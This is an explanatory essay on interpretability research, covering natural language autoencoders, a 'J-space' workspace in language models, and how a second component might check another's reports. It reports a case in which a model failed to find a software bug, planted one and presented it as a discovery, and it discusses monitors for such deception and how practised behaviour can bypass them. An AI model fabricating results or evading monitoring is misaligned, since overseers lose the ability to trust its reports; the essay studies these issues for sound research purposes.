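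Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned each version back into a vector, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. Šekrst and Geld remark of a similar experiment that the difference between the vectors carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to an added instruction. If so, the edit could change the rhyme even if the original description of the state was wrong.

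The descriptions also contain errors. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. A person can read for themes, but a planner that received the wrong king, or the wrong object number, would use it. Errors about the state itself are harder to establish. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a baking recipe that gets a description about dogs. The description is unlikely to explain the computation, but nobody can rule it out.

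Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions can reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A second model then judged, from a description of Qwen3-8B's activations, whether the mark had misled it. These judgements improved early in the translator's training, but did not improve with further training or a better translator design.

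Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. They cite research in which several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. This would be a serious limit, because a claim that something drove a decision is a claim about what would have happened without it. A translator could then describe a state in detail without showing what drove the decision.

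The descriptions were better at revealing information that was in the model's state but missing from its direct answers. Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog post's writer, the period of an old book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, which leaves a translator less to add.

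### A shared space inside one network

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that one small portion of a language model's activations has a special role in what the model can report. They started from *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of the brain's specialised processes can read. This workspace is much like Hearsay-II's blackboard.

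For each token, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to output that token, at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each token its own direction among the activations. They call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, the matrix of these effects. Its contents at any moment amount to a short list of words the model is ready to use. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

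In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the J-space, and when the researchers swapped its direction for that of "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the full vectors for various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

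The J-space also affected reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" became active although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, as if several processes had read the same entry. In a larger test of such swaps, 76 of 192 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

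Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been active in all these tasks but affected only some of them. A monitor that found the word in the J-space would therefore reveal what the model could report, but not what was driving its behaviour.

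This gives some support to the case for a common language. Training produced a format that many processes in the network can use and people can partly read, though nobody designed its vocabulary. The experiments also suggest where sharing is worthwhile. When the researchers suppressed the J-space most heavily, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but accuracy in judging whether a text was positive or negative barely fell. Suppression affected mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps, so written reasoning apparently replaces part of what the J-space does.

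But the J-space belongs to one network that was trained as a whole, so it isn't a language between subsystems. Gurnee and colleagues don't show that the rest of the network consists of separate modules. The J-space contains vectors, and the words are names for their directions. A concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate words. The method also doesn't detect grammar. "Car", "bicycle" and "passes" could all be active without showing which vehicle passes the other, and a list of active words doesn't link a conclusion to the reasons for it.

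The workspace may also be verbal only because a language model's output is verbal. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that generate images could develop a visual component. By the same reasoning, a network whose output is a steering angle might have no words in its workspace, so engineers would still have to build a translator for it.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, examined the work before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they write that they had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication of the experiments.

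### Whether another part can catch a false report

Another part's sensors can show that a report is inaccurate, but not that it is unfaithful. In the bridge example, the radar confirms that there is a pedestrian, which makes the false explanation seem more credible. To catch the error, a second part needs access to the first part's state or to a record of how its behaviour changes.

Reading a model's internal state can sometimes expose a false report. In one session that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some software. When it failed, it inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. "Fake" became active in the J-space before the model's text contained any word connected with deception. A monitoring program could search the J-space for such words with little computation. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider such monitoring sufficient, because well-practised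 behaviour can bypass the J-space, and a harmful habit might do so too.

Engineers can record behaviour without access to the state, which avoids Singh's objection that nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs. They can then treat a stated reason as a commitment. If the braking network gives a pedestrian as its reason for braking, it should not brake in the same scene without the pedestrian. A second part can search the log for cases that break this commitment, or run altered scenes in a simulator overnight. It can't do much of this in the seconds before a crash, and it will find only causes that somebody thought to vary, so it would miss the effect of the shadow if engineers never removed the shadow from a scene.

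Both methods become weaker if the checker has learned the same mistakes as the part it checks. In an invented example, a part gives a false reason in 10 percent of cases, and the checker misjudges 10 percent of the reasons it receives. If these errors are independent, the checker accepts a false reason in 1 percent of all cases. If the checker errs on exactly the cases where the part does, it accepts a false reason in 10 percent of all cases. It also accepts every true reason, so it agrees with the part every time, compared with 82 percent of the time when the errors are independent. Engineers who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore choose the worse arrangement.

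Training two models together can produce this result. A verbalizer and a reconstructor can adapt to each other's errors, as in the "dog" example, and a high score would then show only that they match each other. Rewarding a part for reports that a checker accepts causes a different problem. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims in the descriptions and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a description that claims very little is hard to fault. They got better results when they used it only briefly at the end. Even then, the judge could check claims about the text but not claims about the model's state.

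Training the translator first and keeping it fixed is safer. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translators for one model still work on slightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in the reconstruction score. Engineers could therefore keep using the same translator after small updates, without letting it adapt to the updated part. They would still have to test whether its descriptions are true, because the score doesn't measure that.

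Shared training can also bring behaviour into line with reports. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about principles such as honesty when someone interrupted it mid-task. They trained it only on the reflections and never interrupted it in the tests. Yet when it had to summarise work that included an invented bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose again to 0.22 when the researchers removed the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", so most of the change depended on those directions. The uninterrupted tests showed that the model's behaviour had changed and that it had not only learned to write about honesty, which the reflections alone could not have shown.
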